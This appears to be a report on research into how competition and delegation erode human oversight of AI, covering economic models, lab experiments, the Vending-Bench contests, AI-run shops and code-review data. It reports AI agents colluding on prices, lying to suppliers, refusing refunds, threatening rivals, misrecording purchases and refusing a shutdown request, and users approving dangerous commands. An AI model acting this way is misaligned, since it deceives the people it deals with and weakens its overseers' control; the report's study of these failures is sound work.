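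Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think their simplifications understate the problem, since layoffs in one industry also reduce spending in others. Some probably exaggerate it, though. In the basic version, a firm produces the same amount however much it automates, so weaker demand leads to lower prices rather than unsold goods. Buyers benefit from the lower prices, but the measure of losses misses this because it counts only wages and profits in money terms. The basic version also assumes that owners spend nothing in the industry. If they do, there is less excess automation. The most distinctive sign of the trap would be profits falling during mass layoffs. When the paper came out in March 2026, layoffs had not been large or fast enough to test this.

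The model is about demand and doesn't cover human control, so people could closely supervise every automated task in it or none of them. It does support the claim that a firm can't stop a harmful trend by holding back alone, and it gives governments a fairly simple remedy, a tax on automation. The tax would reduce the number of decisions that firms delegate, but it wouldn't make them check the ones they still delegate. A country that introduced the tax alone might also push automation abroad.

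### Gradual and sudden displacement

Competition can also change which kinds of firm exist. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, models firms that can employ people, AI or both. In the model, competence (how good workers are at their tasks) raises output at every size of firm, while coordination (how well they work together) determines how large a firm can grow before it becomes less productive.

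How people lose their jobs depends on whether a mixed team of humans and AI produces more than separate human and AI teams would. If it does, firms use mixed teams and gradually replace people as AI improves. In one example, the number of specialists at a firm falls smoothly from 4.6 to zero as the AI's task skill rises from 3 to 3.3. In this case, mixed firms become firms without human workers rather than being driven out of business by such firms.

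If people and AI work badly together, some firms employ only people and others only AI. These firms compete on cost, and a slight improvement in AI can make every human firm unprofitable. In another example, all twelve specialists have jobs until the AI's coordination score reaches about 0.85, and then none do. An industry could also have mixed firms that shed people for a while before the remaining workers all lose their jobs at once.

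Falling wages might give some warning of a sudden change. In the version with one type of worker, people accept lower pay to compete with AI firms until the pay is so low that they would rather not work. If they would work for half of what a copy of the AI costs, AI firms have to become twice as productive as human firms before the human firms close, and wages fall steadily as AI firms approach that point. Real industries would probably change less abruptly, because workers differ and firms have long contracts and loyal customers.

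All the workers in this model produce things, and none has the job of protecting outsiders from the firm's mistakes, so the model can't be used to predict whether firms would keep reviewers. But production workers are often the ones who notice when something is wrong, and a firm could lose them all through ordinary staffing decisions without deciding to cut oversight.

### Could AI centralise decisions?

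The same model gives a reason to doubt that there will be many competing firms. In its main illustration, the most productive firm size is 1.75/(1 − c) − 1, where c is the workers' average coordination score. This gives 6 workers at a score of 0.75, 34 at 0.95 and 174 at 0.99. At scores above 1, firm size has no limit, and in a very large market almost all production moves to one AI firm.

AI is still far from the point where a giant firm would win. For that to happen, doubling the number of AI agents on a task would have to raise output by more than 100%. Imas and colleagues cite estimates implying an increase of about 40–60%. They also expect regulation, competition among AI providers and limits on capacity to hinder such a firm.

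Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, reach a similar conclusion but start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. For instance, a café manager knows things that head office doesn't, such as what the neighbourhood likes to eat.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig compare a café chain whose local managers own their shops and equipment with one whose headquarters owns everything. Managers who own their cafés try harder to learn what customers want, because they could still profit from that knowledge if they broke with headquarters. Headquarters is better at coordinating the cafés. Local ownership produces more as long as the managers' knowledge stays in their heads. AI favours ownership by headquarters because it can record much of that knowledge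 and process far more of it than any human boss could.

Suppose there are 100 cafés, and a manager's extra effort would be worth 20% as much without headquarters as with it. If headquarters can keep track of only 20 cafés, coordination must multiply the value of a manager's effort by more than six before the model guarantees that central ownership is better. If headquarters can keep track of all 100, a factor of just over 1.2 is enough. Nobody has measured these factors for real companies, so the model mainly shows the direction of AI's effect.

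Most of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes from older information technology. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell its shops when to mix dough and hand out free samples. The four largest firms' share of US retail rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Computers probably helped, but mergers and cheap imports could also have favoured big chains. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do. They also list reasons why decisions might stay local. AI may handle rare situations badly, signals take time to travel, and people may insist on human judges and pilots or pass laws against large mergers.

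Even if the model is right, a headquarters that takes over decisions from its own branch managers doesn't gain control of other companies. An economy of two hundred tightly centralised companies would still be multipolar. The model also doesn't specify whether people or AI systems run the headquarters. If people do, centralisation moves power from many people to a few. A regulator might find it easier to inspect ten headquarters than ten thousand small firms, but the ten would also be better able to resist the regulator.

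### Where the models conflict

In the model by Imas and colleagues, competition leads to the arrangement with the greatest total benefit, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that competition can leave both workers and owners worse off. The results differ mainly because Imas and colleagues treat customers' demand as independent of workers' wages. They also leave out harm to outsiders, so their result is no reason to think that firms will check their AI enough.

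The models also differ in the firm sizes they predict. Catalini and colleagues expect one person with AI to do the work of a whole start-up, while Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect larger firms. Imas and colleagues think firms could shrink at first as managers get more done with AI, then grow if AI becomes much better at coordination. Larger firms would make the layoff trap less severe. In the example above, having two firms instead of very many reduces automation from 70% to 52.5% of tasks. But it would also concentrate power, so a government might have to accept more of one problem to reduce the other.

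Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect AI to absorb most of the knowledge that now makes local people useful. That might include the knowledge needed to check AI's work, in which case the shortage that Catalini and colleagues predict would be smaller. But an AI checker could have all of a human expert's knowledge and still share the blind spots of the system it checks, so both predictions could come true.

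These models mostly assume values for the important numbers. Imas and colleagues want researchers to measure how output changes with the number of AI copies, and how firms divide their spending between staff and AI. For oversight, the most useful figures would be those in the warehouse example, especially how often AI makes expensive mistakes and how much of the damage firms pay for. It would also help to know how often different AI checkers miss the same mistake, which a company could test by giving several of them work with the same planted errors. Insurers may collect such figures first, since they need them to set premiums.

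## Experiments on delegation and on markets run by AI agents

In the economic models, a firm delegates a task as soon as AI does it more cheaply. In experiments, however, many people choose to make a decision themselves even when they have good reason to expect that this will cost them money.

### Handing prices to an algorithm

In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) put 300 people in charge of imaginary firms in laboratory experiments in Düsseldorf and Potsdam. In each game, two firms sold the same product to 60 computerised customers, who bought from the cheaper firm and would pay at most 4 points. Each round, both firms chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. If both charged 4, they split the customers and earned 120 points each. Participants played five games of many rounds, usually with a new opponent for each game, and earned about €19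 on average.

A third of the participants set every price themselves. Another third could hand pricing to an algorithm at the start of each game, but couldn't take it back until the game ended. The rest could ask the algorithm to suggest prices, and could override it in any round.

The algorithm had played against other algorithms in a simulation and learned to keep prices high. It charged 4 as long as the other firm did. If the other firm undercut it, it charged 1 until both firms had charged 1 in the same round, and then went back to 4. This rule is hard to beat. A firm that undercuts by charging 3 gets all the customers and earns 180 points, but earns only 30 in the next round, for a total of 210. It would have earned 240 by charging 4 in both rounds. Participants had plenty of chances to learn this, because they saw how the algorithm had performed in an earlier experiment and played 15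 practice rounds against it.

Over the five games, participants delegated an average of 53% of the time when this meant a complete handover and 82% of the time when they could override the algorithm. In both groups, people delegated less as the games went on.

Participants earned more on average by delegating, whatever their rival did, yet they chose not to delegate nearly half the time. Against a rival who had delegated, a participant earned 120 points a round by delegating too and an average of 95 by setting prices personally. Against a rival who hadn't, the averages were 57 points for delegating and 50 for setting prices personally.

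Part of the reason is how some people treated rivals who had delegated. In 44 of the 127 markets with one human and one algorithm, the human undercut the algorithm, waited out the low-price round that followed, and then undercut it again. A person who consistently does this earns about 15 points less per round and reduces the delegating rival's earnings by about 105. That loss gave the rivals an understandable reason not to delegate again. Normann and colleagues think the participants who did this cared more about beating their opponent than about maximizing their own earnings.

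People who could override the algorithm often did. When it suggested a price of 4, they followed it only 50–79% of the time, depending on the game. When it suggested 1, they often charged more, which delayed the return to high prices. When both firms used the algorithm as an adviser, each earned 69 points per round, compared with 120 when both handed pricing over to it completely. By the last game, the average market price was 2.2 with the adviser, 2.7 with complete handover and 3.1 among people who had no algorithm.

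Human control thus cost these firms about 43% of their potential profit, to their customers' benefit. The incentives are similar to those in the warehouse example, where people outside the firm got most of the benefit of human review, although participants here weren't trying to protect customers. An owner who saw these figures would want to take the override away from managers, while a competition regulator would probably want managers to keep it.

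The preference for an override seems likely to carry over to real firms. If so, a firm may reach a high level of delegation through steps that each leave a person formally in charge. Frequent use of the override is less likely to carry over, because participants had to judge one number, knew the algorithm's rule, and saw the result straight away. A manager responsible for 50,000 prices that change every hour cannot judge each one that way. Participants who refused to delegate also stayed in the game, whereas a real firm that earned less than its rivals might lose its investors.

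Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports the result on prices. Normann and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins were higher where both stations in a local market used pricing algorithms, but not where only one did.

### Testing the effect of competition

Normann and colleagues always matched two firms, and neither firm could go out of business. Their experiment therefore can't show whether stronger competition makes people delegate more, which is the first premise of the argument that competition erodes human control.

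A direct test could keep the AI the same and vary the number of rivals, or close the firm with the lowest earnings after each game. The AI would have to cut costs, because an algorithm that works by keeping prices high becomes less useful as the number of rivals grows. If the premise is right, people with more rivals should delegate more often, and even those who dislike the AI should eventually delegate to it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists the evolution of delegation to AI, including the long-run effects of incentives, as a subject for future research, and suggests studying it with repeated games between people and AI agents.

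*Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026) examines how people react to the news that a rival uses AI. In the experiment, 1,395 people bid for a prize of 100 points, either against each other or against an AI system. Both bidders had to pay what they bid, but only the higher bidder won the prize. This rule can give people a reason to bid more than the prize is worth. Someone who has bid 95 against a rival's 100 loses 95 points by stopping, but only 5 by bidding 105 and winning, and the rival then faces the same choice. In about one pair in seven, the final price averaged more than the prize was worth.

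Ferraz and Houf varied what they told people about their opponent independently of who the opponent actually was. Telling people that the opponent was or might be human raised the typical price by 6.7 points. Telling them that it was or might be an AI trained to play optimally lowered the price by 8.8 points. Mentioning "an AI" without further description made no clear difference.

In Critch's stories, automated rivals push firms into a race. The people in this auction who expected a strong machine opponent competed less hard, which counts a little against that picture. But they had no AI to bid for them, and they could drop out of a round without losing their livelihood, whereas a haulier that gives up on competing with automated rivals has to close.

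### Trusting AI with the next task

People also have to decide how far to trust an AI system when they give it a new kind of work. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use what looked like one AI system for checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers had written its answers in advance to fix its accuracy on each task. In each of 7,200 trials, a participant either accepted the AI's answer or acted independently.

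Participants didn't start afresh with each task. If someone's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next task was 3–4 points higher. They also learned slowly. As they saw more results, they changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as the evidence justified. What they believed about the AI's accuracy was the main influence on whether they delegated. (The paper's abstract says that confidence in one's own ability also reduced delegation, while its introduction says it made no difference once beliefs were taken into account.)

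Suppose a manager at Marlow Cold Freight, the invented haulier, has watched the AI system plan routes and thinks it is right 90% of the time, while a manager with a less reliable system thinks that system is right 60% of the time. When the systems start to write supplier contracts, the first manager's initial estimate of accuracy would be 9–12 points higher than the second's, even if both systems were equally bad at contracts. If the evidence then justified lowering that estimate by 20 points, the first manager would lower it by about 10.

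This could make people check too little when AI moves from easy work to hard work, and too much after a bad start. Participants in the experiment got regular feedback, but a corporate strategy may take years to judge, so a mistaken first estimate could last much longer.

For Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 289 US adults each considered nine tasks from different parts of life and said how much of each they would want AI to do, supposing that it could do all of it. The answers were spread widely:

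| How much AI should do | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| None | 16.0% |
| A little | 17.7% |
| A moderate amount | 25.6% |
| A lot | 25.8% |
| All of it | 15.0% |

People were most willing to hand over communication and travel, where 25% and 21% of answers were for complete automation. The figure was 11% for tasks at work and 10% for mental health and emotional support. The respondents probably like AI more than most Americans do, since all of them had used it and 62% had a positive view of it.

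Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do much of the work while a person stays involved or has the final say. The written answers are better evidence that people want to be involved than that they want the final say. About two thirds asked the AI to help or work alongside them, but only 8.8% explicitly asked to review, approve or overrule what it did. Some of the others may have assumed they could.

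Trust in the AI was again closely related to delegation. On five-point scales, one extra point of trust was associated with about half a point more automation, while one extra point of expected savings was associated with less than a tenth of a point more. Respondents were thinking about their own lives, so a firm that has to match its rivals' costs would presumably care more about savings. But if trust matters this much, people may delegate more as AI gets better, even without competition forcing them to. Reducing competitive pressure, as Critch suggests, would then be less effective at preventing the loss of oversight.

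### Competing vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI systems run businesses without supervision, has built a simulated market in which people make none of the decisions. In the basic test, a model gets $500 and a vending machine, and has one simulated year to make money. It orders stock, bargains with suppliers by email, sets prices and pays daily fees. Some suppliers are dishonest, according to Epoch AI's summary of the test, *Vending-Bench 2*. AI systems have quickly improved. Futurism reported an average final balance of just over $8,000 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026, and by September the leaderboard on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* page showed more than $15,500 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

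In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and send each other money. The contestants in the July 2026 round were Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each knew that the others were AI models but saw only human names for them. They could also write to "management", which sent the same automatic reply to every message and never stepped in.

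All three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody should sell for less than $2.15, and the others agreed. It then cut its own price to $2.14, according to an account by the news site TechCrunch quoted in Reece (2026). A Ukrainian version of the same report, *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), adds that Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused its rival of manipulation but decided not to report it. When Opus 5 then lowered its own price to $2.14, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to management and asked for a fine or disqualification.

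Across all the games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). These counts are a poor measure of bad conduct because a model that makes more agreements has more to break, and because customers benefit when a price-fixing agreement collapses.

GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, while Opus 5 had about $7,000 and Kimi K3 about $3,200, as the Japanese site TechFeed reported. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when it played alone, and some accounts, including Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), use that figure when they report that it finished highest.

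Andon Labs ran another contest in September with newer models, including Grok 4.7 from Elon Musk's AI company, and reported the results in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The table compares the models' results in both contests with their results when they had no rivals.

| Contest | Model | Average balance alone | Average balance against rivals | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
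| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | Proposed a price floor and undercut it; broke 2 agreements |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games; broke 11 agreements |
| July | Kimi K3 | – | about $3,200 | Broke 1 agreement |
| September | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | Refused to collude; lied to suppliers; refused refunds |
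| September | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |

All five models that have earnings figures both with and without rivals earned 12% to 37% less with rivals. Competition in the Arena is strong because customers almost always choose the cheapest option. Real customers are also influenced by habit, convenience and whether the machine gave them their money back last time, so in a real market high prices would probably hurt a seller less and bad service would probably hurt it more.

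### Does bad conduct pay?

If the market rewards dishonest AI systems, firms that use honest ones will tend to lose. The strongest apparent example is in Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026). Claude Opus 4.8 still took part in price-fixing, though less than earlier Claude models. Those models had also lied to suppliers and tried to gain power over competitors, but Andon Labs did not find Opus 4.8 doing either. Opus 4.8 earned much less than Opus 4.7, both alone and when competing in the Arena.

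Most of the reasons Andon Labs gives have little to do with honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, often left its vending machine nearly empty, and kept charging more than its rivals for a Coke even after sales had stopped. It did much better when Andon Labs set it to reason less, possibly because it then ran out of working memory less often. Honesty could explain why Opus 4.8 accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, since Opus 4.7 sometimes lied when bargaining.

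Other comparisons point the opposite way. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, citing Andon Labs' results, said that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). Altman had an obvious interest in the result, but Andon Labs later wrote that earlier GPT models had been its example of good scores without misconduct. In June, Claude Fable 5 started every cartel in five Arena games and finished last, behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 never joined a cartel. GPT-6 Astra had the highest solo score in the September comparison, and Andon Labs says the model never lied.

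These comparisons mix conduct with ability, so the differences between models can't show how much a model gains from dishonesty. Opus 5 colluded and Opus 5.5 did not, yet Opus 5.5 made more money in the Arena. But it faced different rivals there, and when it played alone, where it had nobody to collude with, it made less than Opus 5. A better test would run the same model many times, with an instruction to be honest in half the runs.

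Single transactions are more informative. In one game, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and told another supplier it was paying $1.00. The other supplier matched the false price, saving Opus 35 cents a can. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows it made up the number. This case clearly qualifies.

Refusing refunds was worth much less. Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. The difference is about $108 a game, or 1.5% of Opus 5's final balance.

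Dishonesty can raise profits when nobody punishes it, but in these contests it mattered less than skill. That is reassuring only while models differ a lot in ability. Among equally able models, a saving of a few percent from dishonesty could decide which one a firm buys. It could also influence training if developers reward profit and can't see how a model made it. In Harris's model, selection favours deception under these conditions. Suppliers could change the result by checking the prices customers quote to them, as some real wholesalers presumably do.

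### Cartels and price wars

The price floor in July collapsed because a machine could make more money by breaking the agreement and charging slightly less. Suppose three machines together sell 90 bottles a day. If all of them charge $2.15, each sells 30 and makes a profit of $19.50. A machine that charges $2.14 sells nearly all 90 and makes up to $57.60, until the others respond. The undercutting by itself did little for customers, since a bottle would have cost only one cent less than under the agreement if all three machines had settled at $2.14.

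Other agreements lasted longer. In one, Opus 4.8 raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% and then noted that the collusion had held. It also threatened rivals with a price war if they went below the agreed price.

How readily a model colludes seems to depend heavily on the version. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, two equally collusive models would differ by this much by chance about one time in ten. The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is clearer. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games in July. Two months later, Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. Developers can apparently change this behaviour a lot between models, though Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers.

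Agreements between AI-run firms could also be useful. In Critch's stories, the boards want to slow down together but can't reach an agreement. AI systems that can fix the price of water might also be able to agree that every firm will keep its human reviewers. Such an agreement would have the same weakness as the price floor, because each firm could gain by secretly breaking it.

The pricing results of Normann and colleagues suggest that an agreement would last if enforcement were automatic and nobody could override it. High prices held perfectly when both firms had handed pricing over completely, because the algorithm punished any cheating and neither owner could interfere. They broke down when people kept the right to override. This is similar to Davidson's worry that binding agreements may require people to give up some control permanently. An agreement to keep human reviewers would be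 odd, because people would have to give up some control in order to keep the rest. A law with fines could enforce such an agreement without handing enforcement to an AI system.

AI systems aren't necessarily better than people at reaching a truce. In an auction experiment by Ferraz and Houf, both bidders made a profit in 14.9% of human pairs but only 5.1% of pairs that included an AI. The AI systems had few examples of this to copy, because they had learned from 206 human pairs and both bidders had profited in only 28 of them. Ferraz and Houf point out that machines can sustain cooperation when people build them to do so.

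### Oversight in the simulated market

The vending contests show what AI systems do when they have a target and nobody supervises them. They don't measure a loss of human control, because no person had any control during the contests. A real owner could set limits, read the emails or shut the machine down.

Reading every message would be expensive, though. One run of the basic test produces 3,000–6,000 messages over a simulated year, and an owner who spent a minute on each would need 50–100 hours. At $20 an hour, that would cost $1,000–2,000, or roughly 14–29% of the $7,000 that Opus 5 had at the end of its Arena games. Running GPT-6 Sol for a simulated year cost only $104. A rival that skipped the reading could use the savings to cut its prices. An owner could instead read only the emails to competitors and the refusals of refunds, which would cost far less and still catch much of the misconduct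 that Andon Labs reported.

TechRepublic recommends something similar, with human approval for price changes, claims made to suppliers and refused refunds above a certain value. It also suggests writing explicit limits into the AI's instructions. It cites a separate test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which clearly telling models not to coerce others reduced the worst behaviour across the models. If that also works for lying and price-fixing, owners have more influence over their AI systems than the Arena results suggest, since the mission given to the Arena contestants was simply to make more money than the others.

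Some of the models considered whether anyone would punish them. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and had no clear penalty. Opus 4.8 once turned down collusion as "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs thinks that when Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, it usually did so out of fear of the consequences, whereas an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written about ethics and integrity. Good behaviour based on fear of the consequences would depend on continued oversight. If competition leads firms to check their agents less, the agents could behave worse, much as misaligned systems spread in Mohseni's model once the expected penalty is too low.

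The models' written reasoning is imperfect evidence of why they act as they do. Several models also knew or suspected that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 considered not paying refunds because the customers weren't real. In one game, it called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later considered doing it. A model that behaves badly because nobody can get hurt might behave better in a real shop, but it might also behave worse if it suspects that it is no longer being tested.

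Days before reports of the July contest appeared, Anthropic had described Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, according to TechFeed. Both findings could be right, since a model might rarely deceive people in ordinary use but often do so when competing for money. A firm that wants to know how an AI manager will treat suppliers and customers would therefore need to test it with rivals and a profit target. Simulations are the cheapest way to do this, but Andon Labs has also started a contest with real businesses, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which the early entrants had made a few sales and lost money.

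## What AI already in use shows about human control

Real businesses have owners who can step in, and many have staff, so they can show how people share decisions with AI. AI systems now run a few small businesses from day to day. In many more companies, AI does work that employees used to do or check, and researchers have begun to measure how much of that work people still look at.

### Skyfall's online businesses

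Skyfall AI, a start-up in San Francisco, has bought three small online businesses and runs them with a network of AI agents called Steve. According to Gil's *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (2026), the plan was for AI to oversee pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations while people gradually did less.

A human owner still sets the goals and makes the most important decisions. Before Steve acts, a program checks the type of decision, the spending and the effect on customers against a list of rules. Depending on the rules, Steve goes ahead, goes ahead and tells the owner, waits for approval, or stops. An owner could, for example, let Steve pay refunds of up to $30 but require approval for larger ones.

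These rules give the owner more control than Skyfall's description of Steve as an "AI CEO" suggests. But approving $40 refunds is tedious, and if Steve handles small ones well, the owner has a good reason to raise the limit, perhaps several times. The system also learns some of the rules over time instead of getting them all from the owner, and Steve can rewrite its own code and tests within the owner's limits. Steve records each change, but the owner has to read and understand the record for it to help.

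*Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two agents that kept handing a website update back to each other, because neither took responsibility and one lacked the access to carry it out. Steve eventually gave a coordinating agent the job of settling such disputes. In most companies a human manager would have done this, so the change also removed one reason to have a human manager.

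Skyfall supplied all the financial results, and they are mixed. The first business's monthly revenue grew by 127.7% over a quarter. The second business's revenue had fallen for five years before it stabilised, and it was still 3% below its level at purchase. Steve had run the third business for only a week.

It is hard to conclude much from these figures. Skyfall has reported revenue but not profit, and it hasn't named the businesses. A business that went from 20 customers to 46 would show about the same growth as the first. Skyfall had been running that business on Steve for "over two months", so some of the quarter's growth may have come before then. A new human owner with an advertising budget might have done as well, but the figures don't include that comparison.

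Skyfall set out to buy companies with few or no staff. The news site BetaKit reported that any workers would get a "generous departure package", much like the workers in Critch's Production Web story. An owner who later wanted to take decisions back from Steve would have to find new people and teach them the business. That is probably manageable for a small online shop, but Skyfall hopes to automate businesses worth tens of millions of dollars, perhaps next year.

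### An AI manager with human staff

Andon Labs, the company behind the vending-machine contests, also has physical shops. By April 2026 an AI agent called Luna was running Andon Market, a gift and household shop in San Francisco, and choosing its products and prices, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). The owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large orders the shop didn't need.

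Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. When Luna later recommended firing a worker, people reviewed the recommendation before the worker lost the job, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said the company would step in if a decision were illegal or unethical, and that he didn't think this one was.

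Andon Labs pays for these protections partly because its business is studying how AI agents fail. The Next Web doubts that an ordinary employer would do the same. That seems right for the voluntary protections, but an ordinary employer still has to obey labour law. Andon Labs' AI-run café in Sweden passed an inspection by the labour authorities, whose rules also apply to its competitors.

Andon Market had not made a profit when Luna recommended the firing. An ordinary shop that kept losing money would close, but this one is useful to its owners as an experiment, so its survival is poor evidence that AI managers can compete with human ones. Petersson still expects companies with almost no people to threaten established ones. He thinks AI is about two years from being able to run something like Walmart and five years from running health care, though he says agents do best in simple businesses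 such as vending.

About 25 journalists at Fortune tested another Andon agent, Vendo, by asking it to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded purchases in its notes that it hadn't made. An owner who supervised the agent only by reading those notes would have missed the problem.

One of the journalists also asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a person, and it refused. It had already refused a request backed by a forged letter claiming official approval. An agent that shut down whenever a customer asked would be easy to sabotage. Human control requires the agent to obey the people with the authority to stop it, and the journalist's request didn't test that.

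### Code review after an order to double output

Better evidence about oversight comes from a company that still has hundreds of human engineers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the developers to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and a colleague usually reviews it before it takes effect.

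The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as written by AI. The changes had also become larger, so developers hadn't met the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The table starts with 100 pull requests before the order and applies the percentages that He and colleagues found.

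| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by AI | 19 | 260 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. The example based on Catalini and colleagues' model shows the same pattern. The company produced more code without getting more careful attention from its reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the order, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

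The quality of the code didn't obviously suffer. When a change causes trouble, developers can reverse it with another pull request, called a revert. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer grew about 1.4 times while all pull requests grew 1.8 times, so the share of reverts fell slightly. Developers also didn't seem unusually likely to submit a bug fix in the two weeks after an AI-written change. These measures would catch a sudden collapse in quality, but they could miss security holes or code that becomes hard to maintain years later.

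We would also expect a flat revert rate if many of the lost reviews had never caught much. Before the order, people already approved about half of all pull requests without comment. If the lost reviews caught little, dropping them may have been the right choice for everyone, as it can be in the warehouse example when mistakes are rare enough. But reviewing code also teaches people how their colleagues' code works. If fewer people learn this, the company may find it harder to take the work back from AI later, even if every change is good.

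Nobody seems to have set out to reduce human oversight. The order was about output, and human review fell behind because there was more to review. The company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval only late in the period. Companies could drift into low oversight elsewhere in the same way, without a manager proposing it.

The company is probably an extreme case, because it was enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on spending. It also had a lot of new code, where AI helped more than in old code. Developers chose when to start using AI, so the exact effect on output is uncertain.

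Other developers report similar pressures. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, while 13–23% used each of the various methods of letting AI write review comments on its own. Interviews suggested that a growing number of pull requests may push developers towards AI review, but the survey did not support the idea that AI review eliminates the excess pull requests.

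Anthropic's engineers have handed over even more of their coding. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to its securities filing, as reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. If an engineer spent ten minutes a day reviewing code in 2024, reviewing 45 times as much at the same speed would take seven and a half hours. Anthropic says its engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line, but they can't be reading all of it as closely as before unless reviewing has become much faster.

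### Permission for each step

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users.

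Anthropic thinks experienced users now supervise by letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible for users who watch the agent, but some companies run agents overnight and look at the finished work in the morning. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. Part of the oversight therefore depends on the AI system recognising when it needs help.

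Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models. About 73% of the actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, with 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Only 0.8% of all the actions appeared irreversible. Claude made these judgements from single actions, without seeing whether anyone reviewed the work later, and a person who was involved may not have checked anything.

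Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate could reflect good judgement. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped only 13.6% of these commands. They stopped about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits the finding by Bastani and Cachon that people check less carefully when they expect to find nothing.

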